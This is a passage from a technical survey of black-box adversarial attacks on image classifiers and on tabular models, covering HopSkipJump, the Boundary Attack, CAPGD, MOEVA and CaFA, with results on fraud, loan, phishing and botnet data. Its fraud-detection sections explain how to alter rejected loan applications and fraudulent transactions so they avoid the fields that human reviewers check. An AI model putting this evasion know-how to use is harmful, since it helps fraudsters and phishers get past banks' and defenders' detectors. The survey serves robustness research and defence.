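Square Attack's performance also depends on the type of network. On the vision transformer, its median was higher than RIBA's. Krone and colleagues think the starting stripes are the cause, since Andriushchenko and colleagues designed them for convolutional networks before vision transformers existed. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces the squares with regions that follow the content of the image.

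Square Attack's squares and stripes, like tiles, have no counterpart in a table. In the ResNet-50 test, the version closest to a table attack changed scattered pixels and took more than five times as many queries as the full attack. Genetic attacks on tables use selection, crossover and mutation, which don't depend on neighbouring features, and add rules that keep each row valid.

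## Label-only attacks on images and on fraud-detection tables

Most of the searches so far used the model's scores to judge whether a change helped. If a service returns only a class, most small changes leave the output the same. The label-only version of NES avoided this problem by averaging labels over noisy copies of the image, and it took a median of 2.7 million queries. The attacks below work at the boundary between two classes, the only place where a tiny change can flip the label and so help the attacker choose a direction.

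### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, reversed the usual order of an attack. Their Boundary Attack starts from an input that is already misclassified but far from the original, and then reduces the distance:

1. Start from random noise that the model puts in a wrong class. If the attack needs a particular class, start from a real image of that class.
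2. Take a small random step sideways, which leaves the distance to the original unchanged, and query the model. Undo the step if the input is no longer misclassified.
3. Take a small step straight towards the original and query again. Keep it if the input is still misclassified.
4. Return to step 2.

The attack adjusts the size of both its sideways steps and its steps towards the original as it goes. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps stay misclassified. If far fewer do, the boundary is curving within the length of a step, so the attack shortens its steps. It ends when the steps towards the original are close to zero.

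Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, its median squared change per input value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for C&W and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes per image, while C&W used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes, and DeepFool used 44 passes in total. The Boundary Attack ran until it stopped improving, but the change became hard to see much earlier. In one targeted example, about 10,000 queries were enough to turn a picture of a Dalmatian into one that a person would call a cat but the model still labelled a Dalmatian.

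The Boundary Attack still works when a network's gradients are masked. On a defensively distilled CIFAR-10 network, FGSM failed completely, but the Boundary Attack succeeded with changes about 1.5 times as long as on the ordinary network. It also fooled two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. Most of the changes to those images were larger than on the ImageNet networks, and some left slightly visible noise.

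### HopSkipJump: bisection and random probes

The Boundary Attack undoes each rejected step, so it gets little information from it. HopSkipJump, introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), uses the rejected steps too. It estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, called the boundary's *normal*, from the labels of many random probes. Each round has three parts, which the toy model can illustrate.

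The first part is *bisection*, which repeatedly halves the segment between a misclassified point and the original. Suppose the attacker starts from (0, 0, 0, 0), which has a score of −0.5 and belongs to class 0, and the original is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The midpoint belongs to class 0, so the attacker next tries the point halfway between the midpoint and the original. That point belongs to class 1, so the attacker moves back toward the midpoint. After six queries, the attacker reaches (0.289, 0.289, 0.289, 0.289), which is just inside class 0 and 0.42 from the original.

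The second part estimates the normal. The attacker moves every input by 0.05 in four directions, keeps the directions for which the model still outputs class 0, and reverses the signs of the others.

| Direction tried | Class returned | Direction after sign correction |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1, +1) | 1 | (−1, −1, −1, −1) |
| (−1, +1, −1, +1) | 0 | (−1, +1, −1, +1) |
| (−1, −1, +1, +1) | 0 | (−1, −1, +1, +1) |
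| (+1, −1, −1, +1) | 1 | (−1, +1, +1, −1) |

The average of the last column is (−1, 0, 0, 0), which means "lower x₁". That is the most effective single change, and its cosine similarity with the exact direction is 0.87. The probes have to be wide enough to cross the boundary, because with steps of 0.001 all four would return class 0 and the attacker would learn nothing about the direction.

In the third part, the attacker steps along the estimated normal, deeper into class 0, and bisects towards the original again. A step of 0.42 would make x₁ negative, so the attack stops x₁ at zero. After the second bisection, the distance has fallen from 0.42 to 0.23. The smallest possible change is 0.152. The whole round, including both bisections, takes 17 queries.

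On images, HopSkipJump uses 100√t probes in round t, so its estimates improve as it gets closer to the original image. It first tries a step equal to the current distance divided by √t, then halves the step until the new point is misclassified. If the probes fall unevenly on the two sides of the boundary, it subtracts their average answer before making the estimate, which reduces the noise. Most queries are probes, which the attacker can send in batches, whereas the Boundary Attack has to wait for each answer. With these settings, 1,000 queries allow about 5 rounds on an ImageNet photograph and 25,000 allow about 50.

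### The queries needed for a given distortion

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran both attacks, along with the Opt attack from *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018), on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet photographs. The Opt attack searches over directions and measures the distance to the boundary along each one. In the toy model, this distance is 0.41 if all four inputs fall equally and 0.175 if only x₁ falls. Unlike the label, the distance usually changes smoothly, so the attacker can estimate its slope from random directions, much as NES does for a loss.

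The table gives the median L2 change after a fixed number of queries, for networks of the ResNet type.

| Test | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | Boundary | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | Boundary | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | Opt | 8.21 | 4.76 | 1.06 |
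| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | Boundary | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | Boundary | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | Opt | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

An L2 change of 9.75 on a 224 × 224 photograph is about 6 brightness levels per colour value, and 0.84 is about half a level. On CIFAR-10, 0.56 is between 2 and 3 levels. When any wrong class counts as success, HopSkipJump needs only about 1,000 queries to find a faint change that works on either dataset. With an L∞ limit of 8 levels, it succeeded on about 70% of CIFAR-10 images after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate.

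Targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class, are much harder on ImageNet. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median change was still more than ten times the 0.96 that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright quote for the white-box C&W attack. They describe the untargeted version as comparable to C&W after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but the C&W figure is for a targeted attack, which is harder. HopSkipJump was still improving on ImageNet at the 25,000-query limit.

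Cheng and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 and reported an average L2 change of 3.77 after about 261,000 queries, larger than the median of 2.71 after 20,000 queries in the table above. The two tests used different photographs, and a few hard photographs can raise an average a lot without affecting the median. Cheng and colleagues also found that the Opt attack made smaller changes than the Boundary Attack on ImageNet for a similar number of queries, but in the table its changes are larger at 20,000 queries.

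At the time, Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes, and a full Boundary Attack of 1.2 million queries takes 11 hours. A service may also detect thousands of nearly identical images and block the sender.

Later attacks needed even fewer queries. Mahmood and Rathbun list seven label-only attacks from 2019 to 2021, of which SurFree needs the fewest queries, at most 500 on ImageNet. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Hard-label Manifolds*, searched for a low-resolution perturbation and scaled it up, as ZOO does. Against robust models, this made HopSkipJump up to 28% more query-efficient, and Sign-OPT, a successor to the Opt attack, up to 76%. *ADBA* (2024) describes an attack that compares two directions at a single well-chosen distance instead of locating the boundary exactly, since an attacker only needs to know which direction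 is better.

### Fraud detection: three image attacks on a loan table

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) adapts ZOO, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump to fraud detection. ZOO needs the model's scores, while the other two need only its labels. The paper assumes that the attacker has the training data and uses it to build a substitute model. Label-only methods are still useful against such a substitute, because the best models for fraud data are often boosted decision trees, which have no usable gradient.

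Their public test used the German Credit data, which has 1,000 loan applications, 300 of them labelled risky. Each row has 7 integer and 13 categorical columns, which become 61 inputs after one-hot encoding. They trained an XGBoost boosted-tree model and tried to get it to approve risky applications. The model caught 82, or 91%, of the risky applications in the test set.

#### The decision threshold

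Without changes, all three attacks had a success rate of 0%. Fraud data contain far more honest cases than fraudulent ones, so a fraud model gives most cases a low risk score, and its owner sets the threshold for rejection well below 0.5, in this case at 0.192. The attack software assumed a threshold of 0.5 and stopped too early. For example, it would have counted an application with a risk score of 0.275 as approved from the start, although the model rejected it.

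Once the attacks used the right threshold, all three succeeded on every application. ZOO also needed a new loss, max(P(fraud) − 0.192, −ν), where ν ≥ 0 sets how far below the threshold the attack tries to push the score. The rise in success from 0% to 100% came mostly from correcting a wrong setting. A service that returned only "approved" or "rejected" would have applied its own threshold, so the two label-only attacks would have needed no correction.

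#### Valid values and a norm for human inspectors

Many of the resulting rows were impossible. Of the values HopSkipJump produced, 87.0% broke their column's rules, compared with 47.6% for the Boundary Attack and 1.6% for ZOO. Cartella and colleagues therefore correct each candidate row during the search. They round integers, set negative amounts to zero where a column allows only positive ones, and turn each one-hot group into a single category by picking its largest value. The attacker also can't change four columns, including age and credit history.

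Staff often check suspicious applications by hand, so the researchers replaced the usual distance with one that makes changes to frequently checked columns more expensive. Each column's change is multiplied by the weight

αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

where h is 1 if staff check the column and 0 if they don't, v is the column's importance to the model, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. Take α = β = 0.5 and a column with importance 0.8. Its weight is 0.9 if staff check it and 0.1 if they don't, so the attack prefers columns that matter to the model but not to the staff. The weight approaches zero for an unchecked column of very high importance, and the attack can then change that column by almost any amount.

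The researchers assumed that staff check 10 of the 20 columns. The table shows how many checked fields each attack changed across all applications. Every attack had a 100% success rate.

| Attack | Usual norm | New norm | New norm, four columns fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The new norm helped the Boundary Attack most, reducing the number of checked fields it changed by 64%. With the four columns fixed, the reduction was 61% for the Boundary Attack, 25% for HopSkipJump and 4% for ZOO. If the counts cover all 82 applications, the final versions of the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO changed about 2.8, 5.1 and 1.9 checked fields per application, respectively.

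HopSkipJump was the most efficient attack on images, but on the fraud-detection tables it altered the most fields that staff would look at. ZOO altered the fewest. ZOO relies on finite differences, which usually fail on tree models, so its probes were probably wide enough to cross the trees' split points.

One ZOO example lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 by changing a single field, the status of the applicant's checking account. According to the data's code book, the field went from a balance of under 200 marks to no checking account. Cartella and colleagues call such examples highly imperceptible, but a bank could check this field against its own records. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) argues that limiting the size of a change is not enough to avoid detection, because the row must also be coherent, consistent and typical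 of the data. The type checks, like those of Mathov and colleagues, cover only one column at a time.

#### A production system

The researchers also attacked a real fraud-detection system, about which they disclose almost nothing. They modified 44 fraudulent transactions using a substitute model and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6 (13.6%) without a human check. With so few transactions, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 27%. The gap between 100% success on the attacked model and 13.6% on the real system is similar to what Mathov and colleagues saw when they moved from their substitute to tree-based models.

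The study gives no query counts or run times for any of the three attacks. Under the settings for images, ten rounds of HopSkipJump on 61 inputs take about 2,300 queries. That many predictions take little compute on the attacker's own tree model.

### A label-only attack for mixed columns

Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, designed an attack for tables with both numbers and categories. It relies on *SHAP values*, which divide a prediction among the columns according to how much each contributed. The attack has four steps:

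1. Pick a column at random, with columns of high SHAP value more likely. Add random noise to a number, or replace a category with one that has a similar SHAP value.
2. Widen the changes until the model's label flips.
3. Bisect between the last row with the old label and the first with the new one.
4. Move the columns back towards their original values, starting with the one that has changed most, and keep each move if the label stays flipped.

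Ordering categories such as "married" and "divorced" by SHAP value places them on a scale, so the attack can make small or large jumps between them. Bisection over categories requires such an order.

Kazoom and colleagues tested eight models on five datasets, trying to reach a chosen class within ten iterations:

| Data | Success across the eight models | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 100% | 4.3 to 7.4 |
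| Balance-Scale | 100% | 3.3 to 7.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe boards | 100% | 3.6 to 7.5 |
| Credit card approval | 95.7% to 100% | 5.4 to 10 |
| Forest cover type | 95.4% to 100% | 6.1 to 10 |

The models included XGBoost, random forests, logistic regression and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for small tables. On the last two datasets, attacks on every model except a language model without fine-tuning averaged exactly ten iterations. That was the limit, so even the successful attacks must have used all ten.

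The paper's claim that the attack is query-efficient rests on a count of iterations, and one iteration can take several queries. The paper bounds the number of queries only for the last step, which takes at most K per column, where K is the number of moves tried for each. With 20 columns and K = 10, that is at most 200 queries. The count also leaves out the queries needed to compute the SHAP values. Exact values require comparing the model's output over every subset of columns, which is 16 subsets for the toy model and about a million for 20 columns. Approximations need far fewer evaluations, but still many, and they work best with scores, which a label-only attacker doesn't have.

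Some of the perfect success rates may not involve adversarial examples. In the Balance-Scale data, the class is the direction a scale tips, and the four columns are the weights and distances on each side. If the attack adjusts a weight until the model's prediction changes, the scale may really tip the other way, so the new prediction may be correct. Changing a square on a tic-tac-toe board can likewise change who has won. The results on credit card approval are more informative, although the study does not report how large the changes were.

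In 2023, Dyrmishi and colleagues described a third approach. A generative network picks a small set of vulnerable columns in financial data, and the Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump then changes only those columns.

### What fewer inputs save, and what categories and trees take away

HopSkipJump shows most clearly what a label-only attacker gains from a short input. Under its published L2 settings, the number of bisection queries grows with the logarithm of d, so it changes little. The quality of the estimated normal changes much more. If the boundary is flat, the cosine similarity between the estimate from B random probes and the true normal is about

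√(2B / (2B + πd))

| Data | Input dimension d | Bisection queries per round | Similarity to the true normal after 100 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, encoded | 61 | 9 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 18 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 26 | 0.02 |

A similarity of 0.02 is still eight times that of a typical random direction, which is why the attack works on photographs at all. On the loan table, the same 100 probes give a good estimate in the first round.

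This advantage depends on a smooth boundary and on inputs that can change by small amounts. HopSkipJump's probes shrink in proportion to 1/d and to the current distance, so a probe might raise a one-hot input from 0 to 0.01. If the attack corrects each probe to a valid row before the query, that input goes back to 0 and the probe gives no information about the category. Only larger moves, such as the choice of starting point, can change the category. This may be one reason HopSkipJump lost its advantage on the German Credit data.

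Decision trees pose a different problem because their boundaries are made of flat pieces that each depend on one column. Suppose a model approves an application only if x₁ is below 0.3 and x₃ is below 0.4. Starting again from (0, 0, 0, 0), HopSkipJump first reaches the limit on x₁, where its probes show only that x₁ matters. In the next round it reaches the limit on x₃, where its probes show only that x₃ matters. The distance to the original falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and then rises to 0.34, while the smallest possible change is 0.22. HopSkipJump's convergence proof assumes a smooth boundary, so it doesn't cover this case.

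The Opt attack works better in principle, because the distance to the boundary can change continuously with direction even when the model's output jumps. Cheng and colleagues used it to fool boosted trees with very small changes, using at most 30,000 queries. An attacker who can read the trees can search more directly. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) treats each combination of leaves as one box, since the output is the same everywhere inside the box, and moves between neighbouring boxes towards the original input.

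Categories also make some searches easier. The 13 categorical columns of the German Credit data have 54 possible values in total, so there are only 41 ways to change a single category in a row. An attacker can try all of them with 41 label queries, and every pair of them with at most 820 more. The change to the checking account that flipped the decision in Cartella and colleagues' example is one of those 41.

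## Gradient, genetic and graph search on tabular data

The German Credit table is small enough that an attacker can try all 41 single-category changes to a row. Network traffic records can have hundreds of columns, many of them numeric, and fixed rules link the columns. An attacker can't try every change to such a row, and most changes produce a row that could not exist. The attack has to find a valid row that the model misclassifies.

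### The rules a row must obey

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort feature constraints into four kinds:

- *Immutability*: the attacker cannot change some columns. In their loan data, the lender controls 19 of them.
- *Boundaries*: a value must stay within a range, such as the smallest and largest values in the training data.
- *Type*: a count must be a whole number, and a category must be one of those on the list.
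- *Relationships*: the values in a row must fit together. The hostname in a web address cannot be longer than the whole address.

They write the rules in a small formal language of arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". The rule "if the address contains http, it contains a slash" becomes "the count of http is 0 or the count of slashes is above 0". A rule can also refer to the row's original values, for example to stop an attacker from reducing the number of network connections.

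The first three kinds are easy to enforce one column at a time, by leaving a column alone, clipping it or rounding it. Relationships are harder because a change to one column can force a change to another. Their number varies a lot between datasets:

| Data | Rows under attack | Columns | Relationship rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (LCLD) | loans that borrowers did not repay | 28 | 10 |
| Web addresses (URL) | phishing addresses | 63 | 14 |
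| Intensive care (WiDS) | patients who died | 186 | 30 |
| Network traffic (CTU) | botnet traffic | 756 | 360 |

Suppose that in the toy model x₄ is fixed and x₃ must equal the average of x₁ and x₂. FGSM with ε = 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4), which flips the class but breaks both rules. Setting x₃ and x₄ back to 0.5 makes the row valid, but its score is then 0.05, so the model returns class 1 again. The smallest L∞ change that flips the class is 0.117 with the rules and 0.095 without them.

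### What happens to image attacks on tables

He et al. ran five white-box image attacks on 11 tables without adapting them to feature constraints. On the eight tables with only numeric columns, FGSM often did about as well as BIM and PGD, so a single step may be enough there. On the three tables with categorical columns, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W made nearly all their changes to numeric columns when attacking neural networks.

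PGD changed about half of the categorical inputs. He et al. attribute this to its projection step, but BIM also clips its changes to the budget. A likelier cause is PGD's random start, which moves every one-hot input up or down at random. Clipping to the valid range then cancels the downward moves for inputs at 0, which leaves about half of them changed. These changes give one-hot inputs fractional values that don't represent any category. PGD also seems to have exceeded its budget. Against one network on the Adult data, its average L2 change was 4.42, although moving all 105 inputs by ε = 0.3 gives only 3.07.

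The L∞ attacks also turned nearly every row of the Adult data into a statistical outlier. C&W did this to 14% to 34% of rows, but it often failed to change the prediction.

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) learned validity rules from data about phishing websites and found that only 3.3% of the rows produced by ordinary PGD obeyed them. One of their examples of an invalid row is a page where 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other websites. PGD also uses the same step size for every column, although one column may hold a proportion and another the length of an address.

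### CAPGD: gradient steps with penalties and repairs

CPGD, a 2021 attack from Simonetto's group, adds the rules to the loss that PGD maximises:

loss of the classifier − sum of the penalties for broken rules

A penalty is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows with the violation. For the toy model's averaging rule, it could be |x₃ − (x₁ + x₂)/2|, which is 0.1 at the FGSM point. The gradient of the combined loss pushes the row towards both a wrong class and validity.

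CPGD hardly worked in tests by Simonetto and colleagues, finding valid adversarial examples for only 132 rows in total across 20 combinations of network and dataset. Its small step sizes probably explain much of this. With ε = 0.5 and ten iterations, the first step is 0.05 and each later step is a tenth the size of the one before, so the ten steps together cover at most about 0.056, a ninth of the budget.

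Their new attack, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), differs in four ways:

1. It starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls, as APGD does.
2. After each step it repairs the row. If a rule sets one column equal to an expression in other columns, the attack recomputes that column.
3. It runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget.
4. It adds momentum, so that a quarter of each move comes from the previous one.

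On the toy model, the repair step sets x₃ to the average of x₁ and x₂. With ε = 0.12 in L∞, the attack can then reach (0.38, 0.62, 0.5, 0.5), a valid row with a score of −0.01. Ten iterations from each of the two starting points take about 40 passes through the model.

CAPGD succeeded on about 6,700 rows, including every row on which CPGD had succeeded. Simonetto and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time and measured the accuracy of TabNet, a neural network, under each weakened attack. Removing the adaptive step size raised TabNet's accuracy on the intensive-care data from 10.2% to 42.3%. Removing the repair step raised it on the loan data from 6.3% to 30.4%. The repair step made almost no difference on the phishing and intensive-care data, probably because most of their rules are inequalities, which the attack handles only through penalties.

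### MOEVA: a genetic search with three objectives

MOEVA, from the same 2021 paper as CPGD, needs only the model's probabilities and the rules, not gradients, so it also works on decision trees. GenAttack ranks its candidates by a single fitness value, while MOEVA minimises three quantities: the probability of the correct class, the size of the change and the total penalty for broken rules.

Adding the three together would require weights, and the right weights differ from row to row. MOEVA compares candidates on each objective separately instead. It prefers one candidate to another if it is at least as good on all three objectives and better on at least one. Here are three candidates for the toy model, with the score standing in for the probability:

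| Candidate | Score | L2 change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.42, 0.58, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| B: (0.36, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5) | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| C: (0.45, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.175 |

A is better than C on every measure, so the search can drop C. It keeps both A, which is valid but still in class 1, and B, which flips the class but breaks the averaging rule. A child with x₁ and x₂ from B and x₃ from A has a score of −0.03 and a penalty of 0.02. Mutating x₃ slightly, to 0.48, then makes the child a valid adversarial example.

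In the 2024 experiments, MOEVA ran for 100 generations, producing 100 new candidates in each and keeping 200 candidates for the next. That is about 10,000 queries per row, around 250 times the number of passes in CAPGD.

Genetic search also produces counterfactual explanations for tables, which show, for example, what changes would have got a rejected loan applicant approved. The search has much the same three aims as an attack: to change the decision, stay close to the applicant's real data and produce a row that could exist.

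### Graph search: the cheapest valid change

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that an attacker on tabular data cares more about money than about a norm. A fraudster will accept a visible change if it costs less than the fraud brings in. They assign a price to each change to a column and search for a row that fools the model at a low total price.

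Graph search looks for adversarial examples in a graph where each node is a valid row and each edge joins two rows that differ in one column. The length of an edge is the price of that change. Numeric columns have too many possible values to try them all, so the search uses a grid of values for each. A coarser grid makes the search faster but may miss adversarial examples between the grid points.

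Suppose the toy model has no averaging rule and the attacker can buy three changes:

| Change | Price | Fall in score | Fall per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower x₃ to 0 | $4 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Raise x₂ to 0.8 | $6 | 0.3 | 0.050 |
| Lower x₁ to 0.3 | $9 | 0.4 | 0.044 |

An exact search checks rows in order of increasing cost. The rows for $4 and $6 stay in class 1. The $9 row has a score of −0.05, which changes the class, so the search stops there with the cheapest answer. The greedy version that Kireev and colleagues recommend always makes the change that lowers the score most per dollar. It lowers x₃, then raises x₂, for a total of $10.

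The greedy search usually came closer to the minimum cost than this. Its examples cost 1.8 times the minimum on average over three types of model, but the median equaled the minimum, and a few cost more than 100 times the minimum. Keeping 10 or 100 candidates instead of one took proportionally longer and did not raise the success rate.

The prices assume that columns are independent, and in their experiments Kireev and colleagues avoided columns that depend on each other. The search also needs many queries. With 150 grid values per column, a row with 186 numeric columns has about 27,700 neighbours that differ in one value, and the search may query all of them before its first step.

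### The 2024 comparison

Simonetto and colleagues ran all three methods on the four datasets in the first table and on five neural networks designed for tables. They allowed L2 changes of up to 0.5, attacked only the class that matters in each application, and counted every invalid row as a failed attack. If the L2 distance covers one-hot inputs, swapping one category changes the row by 1.41, so this limit would rule out every swap.

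The table shows the results for two of the networks, TabNet and STG. Each cell gives the accuracy after the attack and the run time in seconds.

| Data and network | Accuracy before | CAPGD | Graph search | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3%, 4 s | 49.0%, 754 s | 0.8%, 68 s |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 55.5%, 3 s | 53.0%, 191 s | 55.4%, 60 s |
| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4% | 19.3%, 8 s | 90.9%, 444 s | 17.5%, 165 s |
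| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 72.6%, 2 s | 93.2%, 58 s | 58.2%, 90 s |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2%, 5 s | 73.1%, 10,472 s | 13.9%, 77 s |
| Intensive care, STG | 77.6% | 65.1%, 3 s | 77.5%, 1,888 s | 68.8%, 64 s |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1%, 7 s | 13.0%, 816 s | 0.0%, 157 s |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3% | 95.3%, 5 s | 95.3%, 548 s | 95.3%, 105 s |

Across all 20 combinations, CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds, MOEVA 48 to 165 seconds and graph search 12 to 10,472 seconds.

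#### How many rows each time covers

These times are for a batch of rows, and the published success counts roughly indicate its size. CAPGD's 6,700 successes match its drops in accuracy if the loan, phishing and intensive-care tests each used about 1,000 rows. The botnet test set contains about 400 rows of botnet traffic.

By these estimates, CAPGD takes 1 to 20 milliseconds per row and MOEVA takes 0.05 to 0.4 seconds, using 32 processor cores. Graph search takes about ten seconds per row in the slowest case. MOEVA is therefore practical for an attacker with a copy of the model, even though it makes 10,000 queries per row. Over a web service that answers ten queries per second, the same search would take about 17 minutes per row.

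Graph search was the slowest method in most tests and usually the weakest. It doesn't handle relationships between columns, so some of the rows that fooled the model were probably invalid. It also looked for the cheapest change, which is harder than finding any change within the budget.

#### The botnet data

CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks on the botnet data, even with 100 iterations instead of 10. This is probably because the penalties for breaking the dataset's 360 rules pull the gradient away from directions that would fool the model. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero and VIME's from 95.1% to 40.8%.

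Testing with CAPGD alone would have made all five networks look robust. MOEVA's results also depend on how long it runs. With 100 generations, the RLN network still had an accuracy of 94.0%. With 200, the accuracy of RLN and VIME fell below 40%, and with 1,000 it fell to zero. STG and TabTransformer held up even with 1,000 generations.

### CAA: the fast attack first

The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every row, then runs MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD failed. CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows where both MOEVA and graph search failed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 where both CAPGD and graph search failed. Graph search succeeded on only five rows where the other two failed, so Simonetto and colleagues left it out of CAA.

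CAA matched or beat every other attack in 19 of the 20 tests. The exception was STG on the loan data, where graph search reduced accuracy to 53.0% and CAA reduced it to 53.6%. CAA's run time depends on how many rows CAPGD leaves for MOEVA. On the loan data, CAPGD fooled RLN on nearly every row, and CAA took 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MOEVA alone. On the botnet data, CAPGD never succeeded, so CAA was 9 to 25 seconds slower than MOEVA alone.

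Adversarial training on PGD examples made some networks much more accurate under attack. TabTransformer's accuracy under CAA rose from 7.9% to 70.3% on the loan data and from 8.9% to 56.7% on the phishing data. But TabNet's accuracy on unaltered loan rows fell to zero. The tests include only one class, so TabNet put every one of those rows in the other class. A network that always predicted the attacked class would score 100% on such a test.

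### Why these searches are too slow for training

Kireev and colleagues give the main evidence that search on tabular data can take a lot of computation. Their graph search needs thousands of model evaluations per adversarial example, and one example can take seconds. That is fast enough for a fraudster with a single transaction, but usually too slow for a developer who needs a new adversarial example for every training row in every round. One of their datasets has about 600,000 transactions. At one second per transaction, a single pass over it would take about a week.

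The 2024 run times suggest a similar conclusion for MOEVA. If it takes 49 to 124 seconds per 1,000 rows, one pass over the 915,000 training rows of the loan data would take 12 to 32 hours. CAPGD would need 15 to 76 minutes.

Kireev and colleagues therefore train with a modified PGD attack. They one-hot encode the categories and allow fractions of them, which gives PGD a continuous region to search. The price of a fractional change is proportional to its size, so if the cheapest switch to another category costs $2, moving halfway costs $1. The region includes every row the attacker could afford, along with many impossible ones, so the model trains against a somewhat stronger attacker than the real one. This training made the models more robust when the developer's estimate of the attacker's budget was about right.

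### CaFA: learning the rules from data

CAPGD and MOEVA need someone to write down the rules. CaFA, the system of Ben-Tov and colleagues, learns them from the training data, using a database tool that looks for combinations of values that almost never occur together. Its attack has three stages:

1. It runs a version of PGD whose steps are proportional to each column's range. It rounds whole numbers and adds up the gradients for each category over all the steps, then switches to the category with the largest total. The row therefore never contains a fraction of a category.
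2. It repeats the attack while freezing the column that contributes least, as the C&W L0 attack does with pixels.
3. It passes the row to a logic solver, which changes a few values so that the row obeys the learned rules.

In the phishing test where 3.3% of PGD's rows were valid, 77.7% of CaFA's rows were both valid and misclassified before the solver ran, and 87.6% were afterwards. For PGD followed by the solver, the figure was 67.1%. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that CaFA is roughly as fast as PGD and that the solver is the main bottleneck.

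On data from a bank's marketing campaign, however, 11.7% of real customers' rows broke at least one of the learned rules and would count as invalid. The rules also missed a quarter of the rows that the researchers had deliberately made invalid.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to edit 11 real phishing pages by hand to match CaFA's rows. About 55% of the pages fooled the detector, and the version of CaFA without the learned rules did no worse. Changing few columns seems to have helped more than the rules did.

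### Trees and pretrained models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two transformers pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. To classify a new row, each model takes as input that row and a set of labelled example rows, called the *context*, and needs no further training. In these tests the context held up to 10,000 rows.

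The table gives the accuracy before the attack, after CAPGD and after CAA. CAPGD can't attack the two tree models because they have no gradient, so CAA relies on MOEVA for them.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0% | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2% | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2% | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2% | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3% | 97.4 / – / 16.3% | 80.4 / – / 35.7% |
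| Random forest | 64.6 / – / 27.5% | 95.9 / – / 48.3% | 49.3 / – / 11.0% |

On the phishing data, TabICL looks fairly robust against CAPGD, but MOEVA finds adversarial examples for most of the rows where CAPGD fails. MOEVA does not find them all within 100 generations. When Djilani and colleagues raised the number of generations from 50 to 200, the accuracy of both pretrained models on this data fell by more than half.

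Attackers can also use a pretrained tabular model as their substitute model, which they previously had to train themselves. They only need some labelled rows as context. On the intensive-care data, adversarial examples computed on TabICL lowered the accuracy of the random forest from 49.3% to 27.7% and of XGBoost from 80.4% to 56.7%. Direct attacks lowered their accuracy to 11.0% and 35.7%.

Black-box attacks outnumber white-box ones in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and the importance of tree-based models in this field may be one reason. They suggest another, which is that researchers assume limited access to the model because real attackers have limited access. Neither reason implies that black-box search takes little compute.

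### A benchmark with a very wide table

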